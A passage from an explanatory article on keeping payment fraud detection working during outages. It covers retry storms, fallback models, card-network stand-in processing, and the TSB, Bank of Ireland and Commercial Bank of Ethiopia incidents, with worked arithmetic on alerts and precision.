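| Parallel | main and fallback | main | main | fallback score, ready early |

A shorter timeout leaves room for more attempts, but the software abandons some calls that would have succeeded. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and setting the timeout so that 99.9% of answers arrive within it. At the illustrative bank, 0.1% is 4,200 payments a day. If the timeout is too close to the usual response time, a small slowdown can make nearly every call time out and retry at once.

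### Why retries fail together

Timeouts usually have a shared cause, such as an overloaded server, so they tend to occur together. With a 0.1% timeout rate, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion only if timeouts were independent.

Suppose the model server is overloaded for 0.1% of the day, about 86 seconds, and 90% of calls time out during that period. For the rest of the day, 0.1% of calls time out, so the overall rate is 0.19%. If timeouts were independent, three in a row would occur on about one payment a month at the illustrative bank. In this example, they would instead occur on about 3,060 payments a day, nearly all within those 86 seconds.

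Each timeout is therefore evidence that the next attempt will fail too. In this example, a payment that has timed out once has a 43% chance of timing out again. After two timeouts, the chance of a third is 90%, so it is much better to use the last 100 milliseconds for a fallback model. Before each retry, Trustly's software is supposed to take into account the probability of another failure, the details of the transaction and the extra time. Polleti and colleagues acknowledge that retry policies still need proper evaluation.

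Retries can also cause the failure they are meant to fix. Suppose a server can score 100 payments a second and normally receives 49. A surge to 120 a second overloads it, calls start timing out, and the software retries each payment twice. When payments drop back to 49 a second, the server still receives 147 calls a second. If it keeps working on calls that the software has abandoned, it never catches up. With only one retry per payment, it would receive 98 calls a second and have just enough capacity to recover.

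Engineers call this a retry storm. It is a standard example of a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how overload causes delays, delays cause retries, and retries maintain the overload. In the worst case, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the storm spreads to several services and availability collapses. *RetryGuard* (2025) finds that the retry rate rises very sharply when requests exceed capacity, so there is little warning. This is a practical concern for Trustly, whose gaming customers bring sudden surges in traffic on American football weekends.

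In an example from Amazon, a request passes through five layers of software and each layer makes up to three attempts, so a failing database at the bottom can receive 243 times its usual load. Amazon usually retries at only one layer and limits the total number of retries. A limit of one retry for every ten payments would hold the server in the earlier example to about 54 calls a second.

Longer, randomized waits between attempts also spread out the load, but a payment with a 300-millisecond limit leaves little time for them. Retries can also corrupt data. If the scoring call updates the customer's tally of recent payments, three attempts could count one purchase three times and make the customer look more suspicious. The bank can avoid this by giving each payment an identifier and counting each identifier only once.

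Adding servers helps only if the remaining ones can carry the load when one fails. If three servers each run at 70% of capacity and one stops, the other two have to run at 105%. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes how such an overload can take down every copy of a service, one after another.

### Spare models for large payments

Calling a fallback model in parallel with the main model avoids the delay of calling it after the main model fails. Doing this for every payment takes much more computing. With three fallback models, the illustrative bank would make 196 calls a second instead of 49.

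Polleti and colleagues suggest calling the spare models only for payments where a mistake would cost the most. If the bank calls all three spares for the largest 5% of payments, the total rises to about 56 calls a second, 15% more than normal. If those payments carry half of the money (an invented but plausible share), the bank protects half of the value with a twentieth of the extra computing needed to call the spares for every payment.

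Unlike retries, parallel calls also add no extra work when a model fails, because the software makes the same calls every time. They help only if the spare models run on different machines, since a surge that overloads shared servers will stop all the models at once.

Smaller payments get less protection under this rule, and a thief who works out the limit can stay below it. Twenty stolen payments of €100 cost the bank as much as one of €2,000. The bank could apply the rule to a customer's total over the last hour as well as to each payment, if it can still calculate that total.

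### What Trustly measured

Polleti and colleagues found that PR-AUC was at most about 9.09% lower for a fallback model than for the main model, compared with 58.06% lower for the built-in model. They don't give the PR-AUC values or say whether these are relative drops. If they are, and the main model had a PR-AUC of 0.60, the worst fallback would have about 0.55 and the built-in model about 0.25.

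These numbers can't be converted into money lost, because PR-AUC summarises performance across all thresholds and a bank uses one. Each fallback model also needs its own threshold. A model with less evidence tends to give fraudulent payments lower scores, so the main model's threshold would let more of them through.

Trustly reports that less than 0.00001% of its volume, or fewer than one payment in ten million, reached the built-in model. At five million payments a month (the paper gives only "millions"), that is at most six payments a year. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, the built-in model would receive a fraudulent payment at most about once every 170 years.

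The share is equivalent to about three seconds of a year's traffic, whatever the volume. If every other model were down for an hour, the built-in model would receive roughly 6,900 payments, more than a thousand times the number implied by the reported share. The figure is therefore good evidence that Trustly had no long outage of that kind during the period it measured, whose length it doesn't state. It is hardly any evidence of how well the built-in model would stop fraud during one.

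A fallback that almost never runs can also break without anyone noticing. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage at the company around 2001. The website showed shipping speeds from a cache, a local copy of the data, and if the cache failed, the web servers queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and it locked up. The whole website went down, followed by Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database.

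Amazon now avoids fallbacks where it can and works on making the main system more reliable instead. A payment firm like Trustly can't fully follow that advice, because it depends on data from other companies' systems. But where a fallback is essential, Amazon advises running it continuously in production, which is easy to do here. The built-in model could score every payment in the background while the main model makes the decisions. The illustrative bank would then have about 3,360 frauds a day for comparing the two models, and would notice a broken built-in model within hours. It would still be worth letting the built-in model decide a small share of payments, because background scoring does not test the switch from one model to the other.

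### One model that tolerates gaps

The alternative is a single model trained to handle missing groups of data. Polleti and colleagues prefer separate models because their performance is predictable. For example, an outage in account data does not affect a model that never used it.

Their objection that nobody can predict how much a tolerant model's performance will drop is weaker, because a bank can delete a feature group from last month's payments and measure the drop for any model. It could even test one tolerant model on all 1,022 combinations of ten feature groups without training a separate model for each.

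The experiments favour separate models over filling in missing values. In Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's tests, accuracy fell by an average of 3.76% when they used models trained on the remaining features, 8.73% when they predicted the missing values, and 12.98% when they averaged over the possible values. The result held for several kinds of model and for four business datasets with naturally missing values. However, the main tests removed values at random, and none of the datasets was about payment fraud.

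*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 12 datasets, removing features and filling the gaps with averages, and reached a similar conclusion. On yes-or-no tasks, XGBoost's accuracy fell by 7.6% with a fifth of the features missing and by 21.8% with two fifths missing. Models trained without the missing features did better, and the drop in accuracy grew roughly in line with the importance of those features. XGBoost learns which branch to follow when a value is blank, but filling the gaps with averages bypasses that branch, so the drop in a live system could be smaller or larger.

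A model designed to handle missing data is a stronger alternative than one whose missing values are filled in. *InterFuse* uses a learned marker for each missing output. The researchers removed its four optional sources one at a time, and also removed outputs from all four at random, at increasing rates. The table compares the results with those of a single-model baseline that had complete data. It shows the difference in the share of risky payments found among the 1% with the highest scores.

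| Optional outputs removed | InterFuse | Simple combination of the same models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +5.44 points | +1.99 |
| 25% | +4.58 | +0.82 |
| 50% | +2.91 | −0.91 |
| 75% | +0.72 | −3.06 |
| All | −1.26 | −4.62 |

The test set contained 7,872 risky payments, so one percentage point is about 79 of them. InterFuse found 428 more than the baseline when it had all its data and 99 fewer when it had only the current transaction. These results favour a model that tolerates missing data when gaps are partial, and suggest that a bank should at least try a dedicated model for cases where only the current transaction is available. InterFuse also had many gaps to learn from, because even before the test, the user's history was available for only 69% of payments and the graph of connections for 45%. If a provider rarely fails, the bank would have few such examples and would have to create them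 by deleting data during training.

That training can make a model less accurate on normal days. *zScore-N* (2026) scores the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets, and its developers trained one version with inputs deliberately hidden. At one level of missing data, its error was 11.2 points, against 36.9 for the formula it was copying. But on complete data, its error was 7.96 points, against 0.86 for an ordinary network. A bank that has complete data 99.9% of the time might reasonably decide against this training.

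Training on every combination of gaps would also be slow and isn't necessary. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (2024) samples combinations during training and shares parameters among them, so one set of components can handle them all. Sharing also helps when examples are scarce. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) points out that separate models become unreliable when each has only a small part of the data.

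A model that tolerates missing data does not help when it is down or too slow, which are two of Trustly's four failures. The bank therefore needs a second model on another machine anyway, and the remaining choice is how many partial data gaps separate models should handle. A sensible starting point is one tolerant main model, dedicated fallbacks for the one or two large gaps where they clearly do better, and a small built-in model. Nobody appears to have compared tolerant models with dedicated fallbacks in a published study of the same bank's payments during a real outage. Polleti's later post describes the same design without new results.

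### Customers and criminals during an outage

Both approaches learn mostly from normal days. Catoire and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a model for a given gap. The first uses only past cases in which that gap occurred. This is valid whatever caused the gap, provided the model is suitable and there are enough cases. The second uses every case that has the remaining data, with or without the gap. Trustly's method is close to the second, which provides far more examples but assumes that payments during an outage resemble the rest.

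During an outage, customers whose payments fail try again, which raises their count of recent attempts. A fallback model without account data has to rely more on features like that count, so it could depend most on the features that the outage has distorted. Revolut's *Evaluating the Contribution of Open Banking Data to Credit Scoring Performance* (2025) shows a similar shift in a credit model, where the company's own app data became the most important input for customers without Open Banking data.

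A fallback model's performance is predictable only while the mix of frauds stays the same, and criminals who notice an outage can change that mix deliberately. Suppose a fallback catches 90% of frauds that show up in the payment history and 20% of those that only device data would reveal. If these normally make up 80% and 20% of frauds, its recall is 76%. If criminals switch tactics until the mix is 40% and 60%, recall falls to 48%, even though the model and the data it uses have not changed.

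Some fraudsters can cause data to be missing, for example by blocking the collection of device data. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) studies people who hide unfavourable information to get a better decision, and designs models that give them no reason to do so. Likewise, hiding data from a bank should never make approval more likely, so the bank should record why a value is missing. If the data provider is down for everyone, the fallback model can take over. If one customer's device data is missing while the provider is working, the bank can ask for extra verification.

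The best test of a fallback model is a past outage, once the labels arrive. The illustrative bank has about 140 frauds an hour. If the bank expected the fallback to catch 65% of them, chance alone would typically move the result by about four percentage points either way. A one-hour outage could therefore reveal a large shortfall, but detecting a small one would take several outages.

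## Card payments approved while the bank is offline

A fallback model can score a payment only if some of the bank's systems still respond. When none do, the card network approves or declines the payment in the bank's place. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, this backup is as old as Visa's network and covers every card issuer on the network.

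### How stand-in processing works

Under Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025), a payment goes through these steps:

1. The network forwards the shop's request to the issuing bank and waits for a set time.
2. If no answer arrives, the network passes the request to its stand-in system, or to another provider the bank has chosen.
3. The stand-in system checks the card's security codes and compares the payment with limits the bank chose beforehand, including a daily limit for each card.
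4. The network approves or declines, and the shop receives the answer in the usual way.
5. The network sends the bank a record of each decision, called an advice. Once its systems are back, the bank takes the approved payments out of customers' accounts.

Even when a bank is online, its fraud model can hang past the card network's time limit, and the network may then approve a payment that the model would have declined.

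The security codes show that the card is genuine. The chip produces a new code for each payment, which a thief cannot copy onto a counterfeit card, and Mastercard requires the stand-in system to check that code. Checking the PIN is optional, so a thief who has stolen the real card can still get a payment approved. So can someone who types a stolen number into a website that asks for no further proof. The stand-in system also doesn't have the bank's records of the customer's devices or, normally, the account balance.

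The remaining protection is the spending limit on each card. If a bank allows €400 a day per card (an invented figure), one stolen card costs it at most €400 a day. But a thief with 500 stolen card numbers could take €200,000 a day, or spend €60 on each card and stay well below the limit.

The bank is liable for every payment the stand-in system approves, but it can only raise Mastercard's default limits, not lower them. A bank may block stand-in approvals only in narrow cases, such as unused ranges of card numbers. Mastercard can start declining stand-in requests for a range of cards if it detects fraud there.

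Step 5 can also go wrong. In August 2026, Marqeta, which runs card programmes for other firms, reported that a networking fault was delaying advices for Mastercard payments (Marqeta's *Intermittent STIPs on the Mastercard network* (2026) gives the timeline). Until the advices arrive, the bank's recorded balances are too high. A customer who had €300 and spent €250 during the outage still appears to have €300, so the bank may approve another €200. The bank's counts of recent payments are also too low, so the fraud model can't detect a thief's burst of purchases during the outage. A bank that has just recovered should load the missing advices before it relies on its balances or payment counts.

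### Visa's fixed rules and two outages in 2019

The older, rule-based form of stand-in processing approved 67% of payments during outages, compared with 93% when banks answer for themselves, according to *Smarter STIP*, Visa's account of the system that replaced it. Visa blames banks for setting the rules too cautiously. The rules were also crude, because they treated all cards with the same leading digits alike, whatever the customer's history.

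On 15 February 2019, a large Canadian payment processor went offline for eight hours, and the stand-in system declined all 600,000 payments. A month earlier, on 17 January, one of the largest banks in Latin America was offline for three hours, and Visa reports 200,000 declined payments and an approval rate of 49%. If both numbers are exact, there were about 392,000 payments in total. If 200,000 was the total, about 102,000 were declined.

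Visa counted 101 million payments a year that arrived during outages. If the 26-percentage-point gap applied to all of them, stand-in processing refused about 26 million payments a year that the banks would have approved.

### A model that copies the bank

In October 2020, Visa launched a replacement called Smarter STIP, which predicts what the bank would have decided. It uses a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier items. Here the sequence is a card's past payments. The model can learn, for example, that a bank usually approves a particular customer's supermarket purchases on Friday evenings.

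Visa trained the network on six months of data, with billions of payments, and built separate models for six regions. Nearly all the examples came from times when the banks were online. Payments made during outages were too few and had no reliable labels, because nobody knows what the bank would have answered. Visa reports that the models matched the banks' decisions more than 95% of the time, and that over six months their approval rate stayed within 1% of the banks' on average.

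The match rate is less impressive than it sounds. If banks approve 93% of payments, a system that approved everything would match them 93% of the time. For 1,000 payments, with a match rate of 95% and equal approval rates, the decisions would divide like this:

| | Bank would approve | Bank would decline |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 905 | 25 |
| Model declines | 25 | 45 |

The model would let through 25 of the 70 payments that the bank would have stopped, or 36%.

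Visa states that "Smarter STIP is not a fraud model". Most declines are for reasons such as a low balance or a spending limit, and only a small portion are for suspected fraud. At the illustrative card bank described earlier, the fraud model raises about 3,900 alerts among 4.2 million payments a day. A copy that approved all 3,900, and got every other decision right, would still match the bank 99.9% of the time, so the match rate gives almost no information about fraud detection.

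The network will probably also give little protection against a new attack because it learns from the bank's decisions, not from what later turned out to be fraud. A fraud that the bank wrongly approved therefore counts as a correct approval. A fraud analyst may also have written a rule that morning to stop a new scheme, which six months of older decisions would not reflect. Visa (2020) announced that the system would keep learning from live transactions, which should help over time, but an offline bank makes no new decisions for it to learn from.

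A card network can cover part of this gap with its own fraud score, such as Visa Advanced Authorization. That score doesn't need the issuing bank to be online, so a stand-in decision could in principle use it.

Visa found that approval rates rose by more than 30% for online and other remote payments, and by 20% for payments in person, during an outage at the Swiss bank UBS. Visa's account does not give the number of additional payments that were fraudulent. As a rough estimate, a three-hour outage at the illustrative bank would affect about 529,000 payments, and raising approvals from 67% to 93% would let through 138,000 more. At the usual fraud rate of 0.08%, about 110 of those would be fraudulent. If criminals noticed the outage and attempted ten times as much fraud, about 1,100 would be. Whether the extra sales justify the extra fraud depends on how the cost of a fraud compares with the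 cost of a refused customer.

### What the networks offer in 2026

Visa still sells Smarter STIP and advertises "up to 95% accuracy" on its product page. According to the footnote, that figure comes from an internal simulation on transactions from the last quarter of 2019. The evidence is now seven years old and predates both the product's launch and the pandemic's changes to how people shop.

Visa's claim about declines has also changed. In 2020, Visa announced that the system could cut declines by up to 50% in some cases. Visa's *Downtime can be costly for banks and financial institutions. AI can help* (2023) cites the same analysis of a single American bank but claims up to 50% more approvals. Starting from a 67% approval rate, halving the declines would raise the rate to 83.5%, while 50% more approvals would raise it to just over 100%.

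Mastercard added three optional features to its own service in October 2023, which Mastercard (2023) presented as a way to keep payments going through planned and unplanned outages:

- Dynamic Decisioning uses AI to decide on the bank's behalf.
- Account Balance Listing lets the bank share a spending limit for each card.
- Contingency Manager lets the bank prepare different sets of limits and switch between them automatically under conditions it has defined.

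All three are still available. Mastercard's *Payment Resiliency* attributes a 20% increase in approval rates to Dynamic Decisioning. Dynamic Decisioning uses more than 200 variables to "mirror issuer patterns", so the objection to copying past decisions also applies to it.

Account Balance Listing addresses a common reason for ordinary declines, but its spending limits can be out of date. If a bank sends the list at midnight and a customer spends the money at noon, a stand-in system that checks only the list would approve the same amount again in the afternoon. Contingency Manager looks like the most useful of the three for fraud. Mastercard gives scheduled maintenance and cyberattacks as examples of disruptions that a bank can plan for separately. A bank could allow generous spending during a planned update and use the default limits when it suspects an attacker caused the outage.

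### Customers who spend money they don't have

On 15 August 2023, Bank of Ireland's app and online banking went offline, but cards and cash machines kept working, according to the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ (2023). Some customers found they could move more money than they had into accounts elsewhere, such as Revolut, and then withdraw it as cash, a method that RTÉ's *Bank of Ireland's reputation tainted by IT failures* explains. Videos of the "free money" spread on social media, queues formed at cash machines, and police stood guard at some of them.

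The bank had kept some limits. Customers could withdraw up to €500 with the bank's card, or up to €1,000 through a transfer to another account (Grantham-Philips, 2023, *Social media frenzy about ‘free money’ at Bank of Ireland ATMs*). The bank later debited the full amounts. Its chief executive, Myles O'Grady, said the priority had been to let every customer keep using cash and cards, and he offered interest-free temporary overdrafts to those affected (RTÉ's *Bank of Ireland CEO apologises for technology outage*). The bank had already paid a €24.5 million fine in 2021 for weak plans to keep services running during a serious IT failure. The Central Bank of Ireland promised to establish the root cause, but said it could not release confidential information about any institution.

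The fault at the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia on 16 March 2024 cost much more. Customers found that they could withdraw or transfer more than they had, and word spread quickly among university students. About 490,000 transactions went through before the bank reacted, according to Techpoint Africa's *Commercial Bank of Ethiopia recovers $10 million* (2024), although many may have been ordinary payments. Early reports put the loss at $40 million, but the bank estimated that 25,761 customers had taken 801.4 million birr, or about $14 million.

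allAfrica reported that 10,727 of those customers had enough money in their accounts to cover what they had taken, and that the bank reclaimed 44.6 million birr from them within a day. So about 42% of the customers accounted for less than 6% of the money. The other 15,000 or so had taken an average of about 50,000 birr each, or roughly $880. The bank also asked other banks to freeze 118 million birr that customers had moved out.

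The bank eventually recovered 99.13% of the total, according to APA News, which also reported that the bank linked the incident to an IT system upgrade. As part of the recovery, the bank published the names and photographs of people it accused, and rights groups objected.

In both cases, customers used their own accounts under their own names, so the bank knew whom to ask for the money. Fraud models instead look for third-party fraud, in which a thief uses someone else's card or account and usually moves the proceeds out of reach. This difference greatly affects recovery, which was more than 99% in Ethiopia, against 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims on Pix in 2025.

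In the data, however, a customer who suddenly sends €1,000 to their own account at another bank and withdraws it in cash late at night can look much like a thief who has taken over the account. If the bank later labels these overdrawn transfers as fraud, its next model will be more likely to flag customers who move money between their own accounts.

A missing balance check also increases losses from real fraud. Normally, a thief who takes over a current account with €40 in it and no overdraft can steal only €40. If the bank stops checking balances and relies on a €1,000 emergency limit, the thief can steal €1,000 from the same account.

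### When the request never reaches the network

Stand-in processing needs a working connection between the shop and the card network. In June 2026, an outage at the payment processor Worldpay stopped card payments at small businesses during a World Cup match (Adams, 2026, *Worldpay's World Cup outage puts payments resiliency in the spotlight*). Worldpay works on the merchant's side, so the banks that issued the cards could do nothing about it, even if their own systems were working. In August 2026, a faulty update by the card network Mastercard left Australian customers unable to pay (TechSpot, 2026, *A botched Mastercard update left Australian shoppers unable to pay*).

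When the bank is offline, the card and the terminal may be able to approve a payment by themselves. The terminal checks a digital signature from the chip, which proves that the card is genuine, and the chip can check the PIN. The terminal then compares the amount with its offline limit. The chip can also track how much the customer has spent since the card last reached the bank. If the payment passes, the terminal stores it and sends it on later, and under Mastercard's rules the bank has to accept it. If the payment doesn't qualify, the terminal must try to go online, and if it can't, it must decline the payment.

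The limits on offline payments depend on the country, the shop and the card. In many places the limit is zero, so every payment has to go online. Elsewhere, the chip's count is the main protection. Suppose a card allows €50 a payment and €150 in total before it must contact the bank. (EU rules use the same amounts for contactless payments without a PIN, although a bank may count five payments instead of the €150.) A thief then gets at most €150 from a stolen card, however long the network is down. The daily limit in stand-in processing resets each morning, so at €400 a day the thief could take €1,200 in three days. However, an offline terminal can't check whether a customer has just reported the card stolen, and no fraud model scores the payment until the thief has left with the goods.

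A power cut is even harder to handle because terminals without power cannot read cards. On 28 April 2025, a blackout lasting hours hit nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and most cash machines also stopped working. Battery-powered terminals could take offline payments only if the shop, its payment provider and the customer's bank had all allowed them in advance.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, set 1 July 2026 as the target date for offline card payments for essentials such as food and medicine. The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro that would also work offline, and hopes to issue it in 2029. In offline payments, the money would be stored on the payer's phone or card and pass directly to the recipient's device, so customers couldn't overdraw. No bank would see the payment as it happened, so it would have no fraud score, but a cap on how much a device can hold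 would limit what a thief could take.

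## Surges of fraud and changed customer behaviour in a crisis

Spending limits cap what a thief can take from one customer, but not how many customers thieves attack. That number can multiply within days of a widely reported outage, as it did in 2018 at TSB, a British bank with about five million customers.

### TSB in 2018

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept running on Lloyds's computers. Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, it moved its customers to a new platform built by a subsidiary of its Spanish owner, Sabadell. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* to the bank (2022) traced the faults that followed mainly to configuration, capacity and coding. TSB had cut back a test of its data centres that would probably have exposed one of the worst faults. The move was also irreversible, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from PRA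 to TSB Bank*.

*TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis* (Sewraz, 2018) reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not reach their accounts online or in the app. Many phoned the bank instead and overloaded its lines, and others queued in branches where the computers were also slow.

Fraud attempts on TSB customers began to climb on 30 April and peaked on 15 May at about 70 times the normal level. Computer Weekly's *Massive increase in fraud attacks on TSB customers during IT meltdown* takes these dates from an investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May. TSB had expected criminals to take advantage of the move, but had planned for only four times the normal level.

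TSB's chief executive, Paul Pester, told MPs on 6 June that criminals had tried to defraud about 2,200 customers between 23 April and 31 May and had taken money from about 1,300 of them, or 59% (Treasury Committee, *Service Disruption at TSB*, 2018). TSB normally saw about 10 attacks of this kind a day. The bank's software raised about 10,600 alerts during those weeks. The regulator had called these "incidents", but Pester said an alert meant only that the software had detected an unusual pattern. If each of the 2,200 customers set off one alert, about 21% of the alerts concerned real fraud.

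The peak seems to have lasted only a few days, unless criminals attacked some customers repeatedly. At 70 times the normal rate, TSB would have had about 700 attacks a day and reached 2,200 in little more than three days. Over the whole 39 days, criminals targeted an average of about 56 customers a day, nearly six times normal.

The software texted customers to ask whether a payment it had flagged was genuine. If a customer didn't reply, the bank blocked the account until staff could speak to them. An alert could therefore lead to a phone call, and at times staff answered only one in ten calls to the fraud line. Pester acknowledged reports of customers waiting five, seven or nine hours. TSB also failed to refund victims by the end of the next business day, as the law required.

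The regulators found that TSB had prepared for a much shorter crisis. Its incident playbooks covered the first 48 hours, and its rehearsals assumed that staff would fix faults within a few days. The fraud peaked 23 days after the move, and the bank didn't return to normal until 10 December.

The failure cost TSB £330 million in compensation, fraud losses and other expenses, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Fraud was probably a small part of that. If each of the 1,300 victims had lost £24,550, as one self-employed print-maker did, they would have lost about £32 million in total. In December 2022, the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million, after a 30% discount for settling, according to the Bank of England. The bank's former chief information officer also had to pay £81,620, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final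 notice from PRA to former TSB Bank plc CIO*.

### How the outage helped the criminals

The print-maker's case shows how the fraud worked. He could not log in on 15 May. The next day, while he was on the phone to TSB, a caller claiming to be from the bank's business team rang his mobile and offered to help him get into his account. TSB staff advised him to take the call. Hours later, the fraud team told him the money had gone. TSB refunded him on 21 May.

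A customer who gets such a call can normally hang up and ring the bank on a number they know, but when TSB's customers tried this, often nobody answered. Many also couldn't log in to check whether money was leaving their accounts. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority, told MPs that TSB's repairs had caused its systems to send customers messages they shouldn't have received. An odd message from TSB was therefore no longer a clear sign of a scam.

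The security firm Wandera counted 843% more phishing attacks (fake messages that trick people into giving away their login details) on TSB customers in May than in April, according to Computer Weekly. TSB's chairman, Richard Meddings, wrote the following January that for a fortnight almost all bank fraud in the UK was aimed at TSB customers (*Learning the lessons of the TSB fraud attack*). He gave no figures, but if he was right, much of the surge was fraud that other banks would otherwise have faced. That would mean a bank can have a huge surge in a month when national fraud figures hardly change.

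### The arithmetic of 70 times the fraud

In the earlier example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Suppose that is one day's traffic and fraud rises to 70 times the normal level. This is a severe test, because it applies to all fraud a multiple that TSB saw for a single kind of attack. If the total stays at 1,000,000, 70,000 payments are fraudulent and 930,000 are genuine. The model still wrongly flags 0.2% of the genuine payments. The last two columns show the results if the new frauds are also harder to recognise.

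| | Normal day | 70 times the fraud | Same, recall 40% | Same, recall 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 56,000 | 28,000 | 7,000 |
| Frauds missed | 200 | 14,000 | 42,000 | 63,000 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 1,860 | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| Alerts | 2,798 | 57,860 | 29,860 | 8,860 |
| Precision | 29% | 97% | 94% | 79% |

In the second column, the model is exactly as good as before, but precision has risen from 29% to 97% and missed frauds have risen from 200 to 14,000. Precision rises because its formula includes the fraud rate:

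precision = (recall × fraud rate) / (recall × fraud rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fraud rate))

When fraud is common, a flagged payment is likely to be fraudulent even if the model is poor. In the last column, the model misses nine frauds out of ten, but its precision is far higher than on a normal day. A manager who watched only precision would conclude that the model was working better than ever.

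The number of alerts is more useful because the bank has it immediately, long before any labels arrive. If recall and the false-alarm rate haven't changed, the bank can estimate the fraud rate from it:

fraud rate = (alert rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With 57,860 alerts, the formula gives (5.786% − 0.2%) / (80% − 0.2%) = 7%, the true rate. If recall has fallen to 40% but the bank still assumes 80%, the formula gives 3.5%, half the true rate, so the bank would recognise the surge but underestimate it.

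Checking a random sample of approved payments helps to correct this. Suppose the bank asks 1,000 customers whether they made a payment it has just approved. On a normal day it would expect to find no fraud. In the surge it would expect about 15 frauds if recall were still 80%, and about 64 if recall had fallen to 10%. However, customers who have been warned about fake messages may not answer.

Once the bank has estimated the new fraud rate, it can correct the scores. A rise from 0.1% to 7% multiplies the odds of fraud by about 75, which adds 4.3 to the sum *s* behind every score. The thief's payment that scored 0.45% when its device and connection data were missing would then score about 25%, and the bank would stop it. But this correction works only if the extra fraud is spread over all kinds of payment. If it is all in transfers to new recipients, as may happen when criminals impersonate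 the bank, correcting the score of every payment would needlessly block many shoppers.

### When the review queue is full

Suppose the bank's staff can review 3,000 alerts a day and normally get 2,798. A 25% rise in fraud is enough to fill their time. If fraud rises to four times its normal level, which is what TSB planned for, the model raises about 5,190 alerts a day and the queue grows by nearly 2,200 each day.

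When fraud is at 70 times its normal level, one day's alerts are more than 19 days' work for the staff, and 54,860 cases are still waiting at the end of that day. If fraud returned to normal the next morning, the staff would have time for only 202 old cases a day on top of the new ones, so the backlog would last about nine months. Twice as many staff would clear it in 17 days.

At TSB, the number of open alerts was still rising in early June, although Pester reported that fraud had fallen to two or three times normal. John Sutherland, an adviser at the Financial Conduct Authority, told MPs that the rise was mainly due to TSB not clearing alerts fast enough, rather than to more fraud. A bank therefore can't judge from the length of its queue whether an attack is over, and has to count new alerts separately.

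How the bank handles payments awaiting review matters more than the model's recall. Under a rule like the one on Pix, where a held transfer goes through if nobody reviews it in time, staff would stop only about 2,900 of the 70,000 frauds, or 4%, even though the model flagged 80%. If the bank instead held every flagged payment until someone had reviewed it, it would stop all 56,000 flagged frauds, but the 1,860 genuine customers in the queue would wait about ten days on average.

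Neither result is a good use of 3,000 reviews. When 97% of alerts are fraud, an analyst who picks alerts at random will nearly always confirm that the model was right. The bank could refuse the highest-scoring payments automatically and give analysts the cases where they are likely to change the decision, such as large payments with mid-range scores and blocks that customers dispute.

Phone queues also grow because people who can't get through call again. If one call in ten is answered and every caller keeps trying, each customer makes ten calls on average. A retry storm can keep a model server overloaded in the same way. Around 22 May, a week after the peak, TSB opened a separate line for customers reporting new frauds and moved staff to it from the ordinary lines. Pester reported waits of two to three minutes on it. By late July, according to Sewraz, TSB had also recruited more than 1,800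 people and moved another 700 into customer-facing jobs, but a bank can't do that in the few days it takes for fraud to peak.

The bank's managers also need to know how long the queue is. On 2 May, Pester told MPs that he was not aware of long waits on the fraud line. The committee later found that the average wait that day was five times longer than normal and callers were abandoning a third of calls, compared with 3% to 4% before the move. Bailey warned about relying on averages, because some of TSB's service measures were at 90% one day and 30% another.

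### When genuine customers change

In a crisis, honest customers behave differently too. During TSB's outage, they had good reason to try logging in many times, borrow someone else's phone or move their savings to another bank. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people who had always shopped in person began to buy online. Customer behaviour can drift like this without any change in fraud, and a model trained on earlier habits may score it as suspicious.

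Suppose the false-alarm rate in the example triples to 0.6% and fraud stays at its normal level. The bank then gets 5,994 false alarms and 800 real ones. Precision falls to 12%, and staff get more than twice as many cases as they can review.

Precision therefore falls when customers change their behaviour and rises when fraud surges, so the two effects can cancel out. If false alarms and fraud both triple, the bank has about 8,400 alerts instead of 2,800 and 600 missed frauds instead of 200, but precision stays at its normal 29%. The stability index would probably detect that the inputs had changed, but not whether customers or criminals caused the change.

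### Evidence from the pandemic

Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, measured how much a fraud detection model's performance can drop when payments change. A major French bank gave them records of 480 million online card payments from 2018 to 2021. After removing cards with short histories or very high shares of fraud, they chose two countries, with 3 million and 20 million payments. They trained LightGBM, a gradient-boosted tree model, on three quarters of the 2018 data, tested it on the remaining quarter and on the 2020 data, and averaged the results over ten runs.

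| LightGBM | Country A, 2018 | Country A, 2020 | Country B, 2018 | Country B, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud caught | 21.5% | 0.7% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a fraud outscores a genuine payment | 90.0% | 66.5% | 93.5% | 75.5% |
| PR-AUC | 0.187 | 0.003 | 0.348 | 0.027 |

For the first row, the researchers had the model flag exactly as many payments as there were frauds, so precision and recall are equal. The model caught about one fraud in five or six in 2018, but fewer than one in a hundred in 2020.

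PR-AUC fell by 98% in country A and 92% in country B. Part of the drop could reflect a lower fraud rate, which the bank kept confidential. The measure in the second row doesn't depend on the fraud rate, and ranking payments at random would score 50% on it, so it confirms that the model had become much worse at telling fraud from genuine payments.

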